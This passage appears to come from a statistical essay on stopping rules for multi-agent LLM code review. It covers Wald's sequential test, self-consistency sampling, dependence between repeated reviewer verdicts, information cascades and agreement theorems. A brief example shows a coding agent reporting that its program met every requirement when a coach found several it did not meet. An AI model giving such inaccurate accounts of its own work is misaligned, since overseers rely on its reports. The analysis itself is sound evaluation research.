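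The calibration is the weakest part of the experiment. Morandi doesn't report how many of the 40 debates ended in a wrong answer, but the number can be estimated from the accuracies. At 99% accuracy, the expected number of wrong answers among 40 GSM8K questions is 0.4. The chance of getting none is 67%, and the chance of two or more is 6%. The distribution f0 for GSM8K therefore probably rests on a single debate. For MMLU, at 94%, one would expect two or three wrong answers, so the finding that the judge's score carries no information there is also tentative. The cap rate isn't independent evidence for that finding, because it follows from the same fit.

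With only forty debates to fit, the curve can give absurd results. In one GSM8K debate, all three agents gave the correct answer, 18, and the judge returned a score of 1.00. This added 266.7 to the running total, a likelihood ratio of about 10¹¹⁶. Forty debates can't justify a ratio that large, and the test was less reliable than it implies. Six of the 200 final answers were wrong, and only four debates finished without a decision for consensus, so the test must have accepted at least two wrong answers.

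A developer who wanted 50 wrong debates for calibration would need to run about 5,000 at an error rate of 1%. Correct programs would be scarce instead on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench, where Papamarkou and colleagues found that only 7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's programs were correct. Morandi also simulated correlated scores, but that concerns independence, and even independent scores would not have helped on MMLU.

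### Stopping when the draft settles

Shrivastava had a writer and a critic answer questions over up to six rounds and tested a stopping rule based on how much the draft changes. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The rule measures the cosine distance between consecutive embeddings, which is zero if they point in the same direction. It stops the dialogue when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

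One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The draft grew from 16 words to 82, then 110, then 162, while the distance between successive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007. The rule stopped the dialogue at round four. A judge model's quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 by round three, then fell to 0.62 in round four.

Over the 60 test questions, the rule stopped after 3.92 rounds on average and used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds. Average quality was 0.004 lower, which is well within the noise, but the data were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. The rule works reasonably well on this task as a way to avoid pointless revisions.

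The same dialogues show that stability and agreement can diverge. Shrivastava also tried stopping when the critic approved the draft, but this saved nothing because the critic almost never approved before round six. Most drafts had stopped changing by then, so a developer checking for stability would have recorded a settled answer where one checking for approval would have recorded a continuing dispute.

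The drafts also did not settle on their best version. In hindsight, the best round was 2.73 on average, more than a round before the rule stopped, and its draft scored 0.115 higher than the final one. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the real open problem, which for code means deciding whether to return to an earlier version. But some of the 0.115 probably comes from picking the highest of six noisy scores. If the drafts were equally good and the judge's scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still beat the last by about 0.115 on average.

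For programs, a small distance between drafts would mean even less. Changing "<" to "<=" can fix a program but would probably barely change its embedding. A coder may also leave an incorrect program unchanged because it can't find the bug. To use stability as evidence of correctness, a developer would have to know how often drafts settle when the program is correct and how often they settle when it is incorrect, and Shrivastava's experiment doesn't measure this.

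Morandi simulated a related rule, which stops a debate when the consensus score changes by no more than 0.05 from one round to the next. It distinguished converged from unconverged debates 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Because the rule checks only how much the score changes, it can also stop a debate whose score is steady but low.

### Stopping at the most frequent answer

Self-consistency is a method that asks a model the same question many times, often 40 or 64, and takes the most common answer. Each answer is generated separately from the same prompt, so the draws are independent, as Wald's test requires. This makes self-consistency the most natural place to apply the test to language models. However, the hypothesis being tested is about which answer the model gives most often. More draws make that clearer, but the most common answer may still be wrong.

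In *CONSOL*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) use Wald's test to stop sampling early. They compare only the two most common answers so far. H0 is that the two are equally likely, and H1 is that the leading answer has a 50.01% share of the draws that produce either one. They set beta to 0.949976, far above the usual 0.05, because a question without a dominant answer is rarely worth more samples.

With alpha at 0.05, Wald's formulas put the upper boundary at 0.050024/0.05, or about 1.0005. Each draw of the leading answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.0002, and each draw of the runner-up multiplies it by 0.9998. A lead of two gives a ratio of about 1.0004, which is below the boundary, and a lead of three gives 1.0006, which is above it. With these settings, the test therefore stops when one answer is three draws ahead.

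The nominal alpha of 5% guarantees almost nothing here, because the upper bound on the actual error rate is alpha/(1 − beta), which comes to 99.95%. If two answers are equally common, one will lead by three after an average of nine draws, and the test will declare it dominant.

The rule works well when the mode is clear. If there are only two answers and the most common is four times as likely as the runner-up, the runner-up gets three ahead first with probability 1/65, as with the symmetric reviewer in the previous section. If the most common answer is only 1.5 times as likely, the probability is 23%. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, most questions had a clear mode. The rule used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than taking 40 samples per question, with similar accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks.

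Given the two programs from the question-mark task, the same rule would choose the buggy one about 97% of the time. That program's 23% share of the samples would not have revealed the bug, either, since a correct answer can have an even smaller share. On one AIME problem, a variant of the test took 63 samples and chose the correct answer, which had come up only nine times (14%).

Later methods identify the mode more rigorously. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the mode, and limits the probability of a false certificate under any stopping rule. To compare the chosen answer with a rival, it multiplies a running score by 1 + λ for each draw of the chosen answer and by 1 − λ for each draw of the rival, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the rival is at least as common, the expected score never exceeds its starting value of 1, so a high score is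 unlikely. A separate bound covers answers that haven't yet appeared. Ota and colleagues describe the result as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness".

Guarantees of this kind can require many samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that identifies the mode with 95% confidence, but it can't stop before the 53rd sample even if every answer is the same, so with a limit of 20 samples it would never stop early. The rule Lee and colleagues use can stop after three samples.

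Other researchers have reduced the number of attempts needed by using more information. Huang, Ma and Zhou, in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use prior knowledge of how a model's answers tend to be distributed. They prove that if the tolerated error rate is small enough, it is sufficient to count the two leading answers and group the rest. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, record the probability that the model assigns to every option at the end of each attempt, not just the option it picks. On 90 multiple-choice questions, with the model's probabilities artificially flattened to make its most likely answer hard to identify, this reduced the average number of attempts from 1,593 to 77.

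Accuracy was 72% with the full probabilities and 71% without them. Both versions aimed for 95% confidence that an answer was the mode, meaning the most common answer, not that it was correct, and more than a quarter of the answers they certified were wrong. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it cannot be applied directly to programs.

How much this matters for code depends on the difficulty of the tasks. *Semantic Voting* (2026) compares ways of choosing among sampled programs on benchmarks of short functions. In about 1.5% to 2.7% of problems, the sample contained a correct program but the vote selected an incorrect one. Dai and colleagues used harder contest problems and three models from 2024 and 2025. The largest group of identically behaving programs was incorrect in 52% of cases, usually because the model had produced no correct program. Where it had produced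 at least one, an incorrect group still outnumbered every correct group in 12% of cases.

Drawing more samples can't correct such a vote, so Dai and colleagues asked the model for different programs. For the question-mark task, one program listed all valid outputs for a given input, and another worked backwards from an output to the possible targets. The two programs require different algorithms, so they are less likely to contain matching bugs. The tool looked for a pair that agreed, then used the list to reject the buggy program and select a correct one, even though only 7% of the samples were correct.

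On 175 contest problems with GPT-4o, programs that passed such a cross-check were correct 14 to 17 percentage points more often than those that satisfied a generated postcondition. The checks used about five times as many tokens as a vote. They can also fail in the same way as the vote. When the tool accepted a wrong program, it was often because the model had built the backward program from its original, buggy solution.

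## Independent observations and repeated verdicts on one program

The standard example multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2 for every pass, which is valid only if the verdicts are conditionally independent given whether the program is correct. Having fresh copies of the reviewer judge an unchanged program, with no record of earlier verdicts, prevents the agents from influencing each other through their messages. But the verdicts can still be dependent, because all the copies judge the same program and some incorrect programs are easier to mistake for correct ones than others.

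### Why fresh verdicts are still dependent

The program-specific pass rate is how often a reviewer would pass one program if asked afresh many times. The 40% in the standard example is the average of these rates over all incorrect programs. Suppose half of the incorrect programs crash on ordinary inputs, and the reviewer never passes them. The other half fail only in a rare case, and the reviewer passes them 80% of the time, the same rate as for correct programs, so the average is still 40%.

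An incorrect program that has passed once can't be one that crashes, so the next copy of the reviewer will pass it with probability 80%. The first verdict helps to predict the second even when the program is already known to be incorrect, so the verdicts are conditionally independent only given the particular program, not just given that it is incorrect.

In this example, a correct program passes five times in a row with probability 0.328 and an incorrect one with probability 0.164. The likelihood ratio is 2, and it would still be 2 after a hundred passes. A developer who doubles the ratio at every pass gets 32 after five and accepts the program. Wald's test accepts programs with rare bugs exactly as often as correct ones, about 96.5% of the time, and so accepts 48% of all incorrect programs. The log would show no sign of the problem, because the copies sometimes disagree.

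### Five passes in three cases

How much evidence five passes provide depends on how the pass rate varies from program to program. The standard example fixes only the average pass rates, 80% and 40%, so many patterns of variation are possible.

At one extreme, the reviewer has an 80% chance of passing each correct program and a 40% chance of passing each incorrect one. The verdicts are then conditionally independent, and five passes give a likelihood ratio of 32. At the other extreme, the reviewer always returns the same verdict on the same program, passing 80% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. The second to fifth passes then add no information, and the ratio stays at 2.

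For a case in between, let the pass rates follow a Beta(0.8, 0.2) distribution for correct programs and a Beta(0.4, 0.6) distribution for incorrect ones. These have the right averages, but most of the rates are near 0 or 1. If a program's rate comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution and the program has passed n times without a fail, its chance of passing again is

(a + n)/(a + b + n).

The first pass has probability 0.8 for a correct program and 0.4 for an incorrect one, so it doubles the likelihood ratio. The second pass has probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, so it multiplies the ratio by only 1.29. The next three passes multiply it by 1.17, 1.12 and 1.09, which brings it to about 3.7.

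| | Independent | Intermediate | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass five times in a row | 33% | 61% | 80% |
| Incorrect programs that pass five times in a row | 1% | 17% | 40% |
| True likelihood ratio after five passes | 32 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Incorrect programs accepted by Wald's test | 3.5% | about 32% | 40% |
| Correct programs rejected by Wald's test | 3.5% | about 22% | 20% |

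The last two rows are for a developer who assumes the verdicts are independent and multiplies the odds by 2 for each pass and by 1/3 for each fail. Starting from a prior of 0.50, that developer would conclude after five straight passes that the program has a 97% chance of being correct. The actual chance is 79% in the intermediate case and 67% if the verdict never changes.

In the intermediate case, each further pass raises the ratio, but the growth is very slow. After n passes, the next pass multiplies the ratio by (0.8 + n)/(0.4 + n), which is soon close to 1. The ratio reaches the boundary of 19 after 314 straight passes, and only about 27% of correct programs would pass that many times in a row.

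### Where the ratio settles

The same reasoning works for any distribution of pass rates. Let g1(q) be the density of the pass rate q among correct programs and g0(q) its density among incorrect ones. After p passes and f fails, the likelihood ratio is

∫ q^p (1 − q)^f g1(q) dq / ∫ q^p (1 − q)^f g0(q) dq.

As verdicts accumulate, the factor q^p (1 − q)^f becomes concentrated around the observed share of passes, which approaches the program's own pass rate. If both densities are smooth and positive there, they barely change over so narrow a range, and the rest of the two integrals cancels. The ratio therefore settles at

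g1(q)/g0(q),

where q is now the pass rate of the program under review. Repetition tells the developer how often this reviewer passes this program. Once that is clear, another verdict adds nothing, and the remaining question is how common such a pass rate is among correct and incorrect programs.

For the two Beta distributions, the limit is 0.618 × (q/(1 − q))^0.4, where q is the program's pass rate. A program that the reviewer passes 80% of the time ends up with a ratio of about 1.08, so its verdicts provide almost no evidence about whether it is correct. At a pass rate of 99%, the ratio is 3.9. The ratio settles above 19 only if the pass rate exceeds 99.98%, which happens for about 17% of correct programs. It settles below 1/19 only if the pass rate is under 0.21%, which happens for about 6% of incorrect programs. So for most programs, even unlimited reviewing leaves the correctly calculated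 ratio between the boundaries.

Suppose verdicts are independent, and the reviewer passes every correct program 80% of the time and every incorrect one 40% of the time. The two distributions of pass rates don't overlap, so learning a program's pass rate shows whether it is correct. Repeated verdicts could even separate correct programs with a pass rate of 80% from incorrect ones with a pass rate of 60%, although the reviewer passes both kinds more often than not.

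A majority vote would discard that information. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses the same model of repeated verdicts to study when voting helps. As the number of verdicts grows, the majority accepts every program with a pass rate above one half and rejects every program with a rate below it. In the intermediate case, it would then accept 83% of correct programs and 38% of incorrect ones, hardly better than the 80% and 40% of a single verdict. With pass rates of 80% for correct programs and 60% for incorrect ones, the majority would eventually accept everything. Iyengar shows that voting makes accepted answers less reliable whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones.

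### Evidence that runs out while doubt remains

Information theory gives a way to measure how much is left to learn. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with even odds is 1 bit. The mutual information I(C; V) between correctness C and a set of verdicts V is the average amount by which the verdicts reduce that uncertainty. According to the chain rule, the information in n verdicts is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

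I(C; V₁, …, Vₙ) = I(C; V₁) + I(C; V₂ | V₁) + … + I(C; Vₙ | V₁, …, Vₙ₋₁).

With a prior of 0.50, this sum can never exceed 1 bit, so the contributions must shrink towards zero even when the verdicts are independent. Eventually it is almost certain whether the program is correct, and there is little left to learn. A developer who notices only that new verdicts add little can't tell whether the question is nearly settled or the reviewer has run out of evidence.

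Bringing in the pass rate Q separates the two situations. Once Q is known, the verdicts say nothing more about correctness. Learning the verdicts and then Q must therefore give as much information as learning Q alone:

I(C; V₁, …, Vₙ) + I(C; Q | V₁, …, Vₙ) = I(C; Q).

The second term cannot be negative, so no number of verdicts can provide more than I(C; Q). In the three cases, the average information in bits is:

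| | One verdict | Five verdicts | Unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.12 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Same verdict every time | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the intermediate case, all the verdicts after the fifth add at most 0.07 bits on average, while about 0.8 bits of uncertainty remain. The bound applies only to this reviewer with these instructions, so a different kind of evidence could still help a lot. A statistical test designed for dependent data can use the right likelihood ratio, but the same bound applies.

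### One model reviewing the same code again

Several recent experiments have collected repeated verdicts from one model on the same code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used 114 pairs of Verilog hardware modules. Each pair had one correct module and one with a bug, which simulation confirmed. Three models judged each module five times, with random sampling so that the answers could differ.

| Reviewer | All five verdicts right | All five wrong | Split |
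|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 213 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 205 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 184 | 28 | 16 |

The dependence between repeated verdicts is clearest for GPT-5.4, which rejected about 30% of the correct modules. If its verdicts had been conditionally independent, it would have rejected a given correct module all five times with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and the expected number of such modules among the 114 correct ones would have been about 0.3. It rejected at least 24 of the correct modules all five times. Taking the majority of the five verdicts did not improve accuracy for any of the three models.

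Most of these errors were wrong rejections, and GPT-5.4 approved only four of the 114 buggy modules, or about 3.5%. A single approval from it therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20, enough to reach Wald's upper boundary. Multiplying the ratios for five approvals as if they were independent would give about three million. An experiment with only 114 buggy modules can't support such a figure.

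*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found similar persistence with six reviewers and short Python and Java programs. When a reviewer rejected a program labelled correct and then judged it again, it accepted the program in only 28 of 167 cases (17%). No reviewer rejected more than 28% of the programs labelled correct, so if repeated verdicts were independent, at least 72% of the rejections should have become acceptances.

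Some of that persistence came from faulty labels. Farrag later found real defects in 79 of the programs labelled correct, and a reviewer that rejects one of those programs twice is right both times. These label errors make verdicts look more dependent than they are. They probably explain less in Mahmud's experiment, where simulation confirmed the labels and an audit removed six faulty pairs, although simulations can also miss bugs.

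At the far end, testers rerun a fixed set of tests, which is close to the case where the verdict never changes. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that regrading 6,006 archived verdicts with a copy of *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, reproduced 5,999 of them. The seven exceptions all came from one task whose list of tests had changed. If a program passes tests that miss its bug, rerunning them can show that they run reliably, but it can't reveal the bug.

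A judge can also become more consistent by following an irrelevant cue, which doesn't make its verdicts more useful. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges a better and a worse piece of code and asked twice which was better. When the code consisted of tests, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same answer both times in only 50% of cases, about what coin flips would produce. Adding a remark that the first candidate "communicates in a confident, constructive tone", which had nothing to do with the code, raised this to 81%.

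Reviews can differ more than their verdicts do. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), five runs of one model on the same code changes overlapped on only 27 of the real issues they found. If a developer can check each reported bug by running the program, another review may find a new bug that settles whether the program is correct. Reducing each review to pass or fail discards the details of the bugs it reported, so the bound for verdicts doesn't apply to the full reviews.

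### Estimating the dependence

A developer can look for dependence by having the reviewer judge each calibration program twice. In the standard example with independent verdicts, of the programs that passed the first time, 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones would pass again. In the intermediate case, these shares would be 90% and 70%.

The usual measure of dependence is the correlation between two verdicts on the same program. If correct and incorrect programs each have Beta(a, b)-distributed pass rates, the correlation within each group is 1/(a + b + 1), which is 0.5 in the intermediate case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated the correlation for models that repeatedly judged which of two written answers was better. On one benchmark, the correlation between a model's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and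 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

They also tested how well a Beta distribution describes such judges. Predictions of majority-vote accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than one when they used the Beta model. The task wasn't code review, but for the reviewer in the standard example, five passes would give a ratio of 2.7 if the correlation were 0.7, and 2.1 if it were 0.95.

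With two verdicts per calibration program, a developer can estimate only how much evidence a second pass adds. The evidence from a tenth or hundredth pass depends on how many incorrect programs have pass rates very close to 100%, and that number can differ between distributions with the same correlation. The figure of 314 passes, for instance, depends heavily on the assumed Beta distribution. A developer who wants to give long runs of passes much weight also needs many verdicts on each calibration program.

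### The effective number of votes

Different models can make the same mistakes, so using them as reviewers may not remove the dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 language questions. Each question gave two sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

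Kohli expressed the dependence as an effective number of votes. The average of k independent votes, each with variance v, has variance v/k. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance of the average is v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting this equal to v/n and solving for n gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. By the same formula, adding more models with this correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

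All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli estimates that if the votes had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. Unanimity occurred for 290 of the 720 questions where the majority was right and for 29 of the 280 where it was wrong. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which is useful but modest evidence for nine votes.

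A developer cannot reliably put the effective number of votes into Wald's test, because the formula describes only how much an average varies. In the intermediate case, with a correlation of 0.5, five verdicts count as 1.67 votes. Treating five passes as 1.67 independent passes would give a ratio of 2^1.67, or about 3.2, which is close to the true 3.7. For 314 passes, however, the formula gives 1.99 votes and a ratio of about 4, when the true ratio is 19. The substitution can also overstate the evidence. Four passes and a fail have a true ratio of 1.1, but scaling the independent evidence down to 1.67 votes gives 1.7.

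Kohli's correlations also reflect whatever makes a question hard for every model. Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping questions according to how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Kohli also warns that correlations could be different in code review. Still, the formula is a quick check on a panel of reviewers, and a result near 2 for nine reviewers is a good reason to distrust their unanimity.

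### Correlation that fades

Morandi simulated what happens to Wald's test when consensus scores in a debate depend on each other, and the results look much less alarming. The tolerated error rates were both 5%, and the actual ones were:

| Correlation between neighbouring rounds | Wrongly declared converged | Wrongly declared not converged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
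| 0.41 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 7.2% |

Morandi concludes that the test remains a useful approximation, since even the worst rate is less than 1.5 times its target. However, both error rates more than quadrupled. They stayed near the target partly because overshoot had initially kept them well below it. The scores were also very informative, so the average debate ended after two or three rounds, before much dependence could build up.

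The result is mild mainly because the correlation in this simulation fades as rounds get further apart. If it is 0.6 between neighbouring rounds, it is 0.36 between scores two rounds apart and 0.13 between scores four rounds apart. The correlation between a reviewer's verdicts on an unchanged program doesn't fade, because they all depend on the same pass rate.

In a variation on the standard example, suppose that each verdict has a 50% chance of copying the previous one and is otherwise an independent draw. Neighbouring verdicts then have a correlation of 0.5, as in the intermediate case. After a pass, another pass has probability 0.9 for a correct program and 0.7 for an incorrect one, so the second pass multiplies the ratio by 1.29, again as in that case. But here every later pass also multiplies it by 1.29, because the next verdict always has an even chance of being an independent draw.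 The ratio exceeds 19 after ten straight passes, compared with 314 straight passes when the shared cause persists.

Correlation that fades can still lead the test to accept incorrect programs. In this variation, a developer who doubles the ratio for every pass would accept 9.6% of incorrect programs on an opening run of five passes alone. Simple remedies include counting only every fifth verdict and using wider boundaries, but neither works for a reviewer that never changes its verdict on a program. Its repeated passes would eventually push the miscalculated ratio past any boundary, and the test would still accept 40% of incorrect programs.

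## Agents that read each other's messages

Reviewers who judge a program separately can still make the same mistakes. In most coding dialogues, each agent also reads the transcript (the record of all messages so far), which adds another source of dependence between verdicts. A reviewer may pass a program because an earlier reviewer did or because the coder wrote a persuasive reply, and the reason can't be determined from the logged verdict.

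### The evidence in a new message

The likelihood ratio of a whole transcript is a product with one factor for each message. The factor for a new message is

P(message | earlier messages, program correct) / P(message | earlier messages, program incorrect).

The likelihood ratio for any transcript is a product of one factor per message, each conditioned on the earlier messages. Conditional independence only lets the developer leave the earlier messages out of each factor. If a coder would send the same success report whether or not its code works, the report has a factor of 1 and leaves the ratio unchanged, however detailed it is.

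Suppose a second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, copies it half the time and otherwise judges independently at the rates of the standard example. As in the earlier example of verdicts that copy the previous one, a second pass multiplies the ratio by only 1.29. The other combinations of verdicts behave differently:

| First verdict | Second verdict | Probability if correct | Probability if incorrect | Factor for the second verdict | Factor if independent |
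|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 2 |
| Pass | Fail | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fail | Pass | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fail | Fail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1/3 |

When a reviewer may copy an earlier pass, a second pass is much weaker evidence that the program is correct. With a prior of 0.50, two passes give a 72% chance that it is correct, compared with 80% if the reviewers had judged separately. A fail after a pass keeps its full weight, because a reviewer who had copied the pass could not have returned a fail.

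On average, the second verdict adds about 0.04 bits of information, while an independent one would add 0.10. Copying removes more than half of that information, even though the reviewer copies only half the time, because the developer can't tell which verdicts are copies.

A reviewer that always forms its own opinion, but gives in half the time when it disagrees with the first verdict, produces the same table without literally copying. The usefulness of its verdict depends on whether it gives in equally often on correct and incorrect programs. Suppose that, after a first pass, it drops 80% of its objections to correct programs but only 20% of its objections to incorrect ones, perhaps because a real bug is harder to explain away. A fail then has a factor of 1/12 and a pass one of 1.85, so the second verdict is more informative than an independent one. If it instead drops half of its objections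 to correct programs and five in six of its objections to incorrect ones, it passes 90% of both kinds, so its verdict gives no information about whether the program is correct.

A developer could estimate these rates by showing the reviewer calibration programs together with a planted first verdict. With the right rates, Wald's error bounds would apply again. But real messages contain arguments as well as verdicts, and hardly any transcript occurs twice, so the developer has to group transcripts by something simple, such as the last verdict. The rates may vary a lot within a group.

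### What ideal reasoners learn from each other

Economists have studied how much two perfectly rational people can learn by exchanging opinions. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two such people start with the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shared probability is a good one.

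*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two people with the same prior can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities for an event. After each announcement, the listener rules out the observations that would have led the speaker to a different probability. If each person could have made only finitely many different observations, the listeners eventually have no more to rule out, so the announcements stop changing and the two agree.

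The probabilities may stay the same for a long time before the two people agree. For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a dialogue in which the two disagree, each repeating their own probability for n − 1 steps, and then agree. Their later paper *Rational Dialogues* (2023) gives an example in which the two announce 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4. The first announcement reveals nothing, because the speaker would have said 1/4 whatever they had seen. The second shows that the other person isn't certain, which rules out some observations, and the third and fourth rule out more. A rule that ended the dialogue when the probabilities stopped changing would have ended it at 1/4 instead of 3/4.

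They also prove that any finite sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 could be the start of a rational dialogue. A developer who sees only the probabilities therefore can't tell whether two agents are reasoning well or whether they have finished.

Ideal reasoners who exchange estimates until they agree may still know less than if they had pooled their observations. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a die in private and wonder whether the results match. For a similar case in code, suppose a program works only if two modules use the same unit of time, each module is equally likely to use seconds or milliseconds, and each agent has read one module. Each agent puts the chance that the program is correct at 50%, and would have done so whichever unit it had found. They can exchange that number forever without learning anything,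 but if one writes "my module uses seconds", the other can tell whether the program is correct.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare among ideal reasoners. If each module had a 51% chance of using seconds, an agent that found seconds would announce 51% and one that found milliseconds would announce 49%, so the other agent could infer the unit from the number. But this works only if the agents announce exact probabilities and know how to interpret them. A reviewer that can answer only APPROVE or REVISE would not convey the difference between 51% and 49%.

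The same review gives an example similar to the copying reviewer. A coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be that side. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one flip, chosen independently at random, and both see heads. Each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one hears the other's 90%, the probability rises only to 94%, because they may have seen the same flip. If they also say which flip they saw, the probability stays at 90% if it was the same flip and rises to 99% if it wasn't. The corresponding advice for coding agents is to report which tests they ran and what happened, as well as their verdict.

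### Information cascades

Agents that share only their verdicts can stop passing on information even if each one reasons correctly. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this problem, called an information cascade, in 1992. People who decide one after another follow the earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests, so others learn nothing new from their decisions.

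The standard example can produce an information cascade. Suppose several reviewers judge a program in turn, starting from a prior probability of 0.50 that it is correct. Each reviewer forms a private impression, independently of the others. The impression is favourable for 80% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. The reviewer combines this impression with the earlier verdicts and passes the program if it is more likely to be correct than not.

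If the first two reviewers pass the program, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. An unfavourable impression would reduce the third reviewer's odds only to 4 to 3, so it would pass the program whatever its own impression, and its verdict multiplies the odds by 1. The same is true of every later reviewer, so a hundred straight passes would have a likelihood ratio of 4.

A cascade of fails can start even sooner. After one fail, the odds that the program is correct are 1 to 3, and a favourable impression raises them only to 2 to 3, so the second reviewer also fails the program. Across all possible sequences, the reviewers settle into an unbroken run of passes for about 74% of correct programs and 18% of incorrect ones, and adding more reviewers doesn't change these figures.

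If the third reviewer reported a probability, it would be 89% after a favourable impression and 57% after an unfavourable one, and the other reviewers could learn from it. The developer could also collect every reviewer's verdict before showing them the others'. This would prevent the cascade, but not the mistakes that reviewers share even without communicating.

### Where language models differ

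The agreement theorems rest on strong assumptions, some of which the usual statement omits. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists four that Aumann's proof uses tacitly. Two of them are that the two people's shared prior is common knowledge between them, and that it is also common knowledge that both update it by the rules of probability.

There is little reason to expect either from language models. A coder and a reviewer that run on the same model have different instructions and context, so they may not share a prior in any useful sense. The earlier experiment on agents' estimates of their own success found that their stated probabilities are often too high. Agents may also respond to things that aren't evidence. For instance, the small model that judged pairs of tests became much more consistent when the prompt praised one candidate's tone.

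When one ideal reasoner is certain of something, the other must agree at once, because ideal reasoners are certain only of what is true. In Block's g3 system, however, the player reported that its program met every requirement, and the coach found several that it didn't meet. If the coach had deferred to the player's certainty, as an ideal reasoner must, it would have approved the program.

Some experiments suggest that models defer too much. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) had language-model judges debate their judgements and measured how consistent the judgements remained in the presence of various biases. Consistency fell significantly in the first round of debate for all the biases tested. In later rounds it levelled off with little evidence of recovery, possibly because the judges had come to agree with each other.

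*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) offers the explanation that a model treats other agents' answers much like examples in its prompt. Varied answers can strengthen a correct hypothesis, but similar ones can entrench a shared mistake. In Qiu and Gill's experiments on code review, the critic that raised a real bug and then gave in to the reviewer shows that conformity can occur. One case can't show how often it does. It also can't show whether agents give in more easily when they are right or when they are wrong, and the value of the second verdict depends on that difference.

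### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proposed a mathematical model of debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. In the model, each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to more than two answers, and then uses them to draw an answer.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

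Suppose two agents both start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 0.6. After the first round there are three possibilities:

| Answers in the round | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.48 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Both wrong | 0.16 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

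The new beliefs still average 0.6. Some debates lead both agents towards the right answer and others lead them away from it, and the two effects cancel.

The general proof is short. Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, W its total weight and n the number of answers it reads. The right answer has weight pW. If the agents whose answers it reads have an average belief of p, the right answer gains np on average, and the expected new belief is

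(pW + np)/(W + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The proof requires the symmetry condition that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds if the agents start identical and all read each other. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own answers, so in this model rereading its own work doesn't help on average either.

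A coder and a reviewer usually don't meet the condition. If the coder believes in the right answer with probability 0.8 and the reviewer with probability 0.4, and each has a total weight of 2, their expected beliefs after one round are 0.7 and 0.5, so the average stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues show that this average is a martingale whenever all agents read each other and have equal total weights. If the coder's total weight were 8 instead, its expected belief would fall only to 0.76 and the average would rise to 0.63, because the agent more likely to be right would also be harder to persuade.

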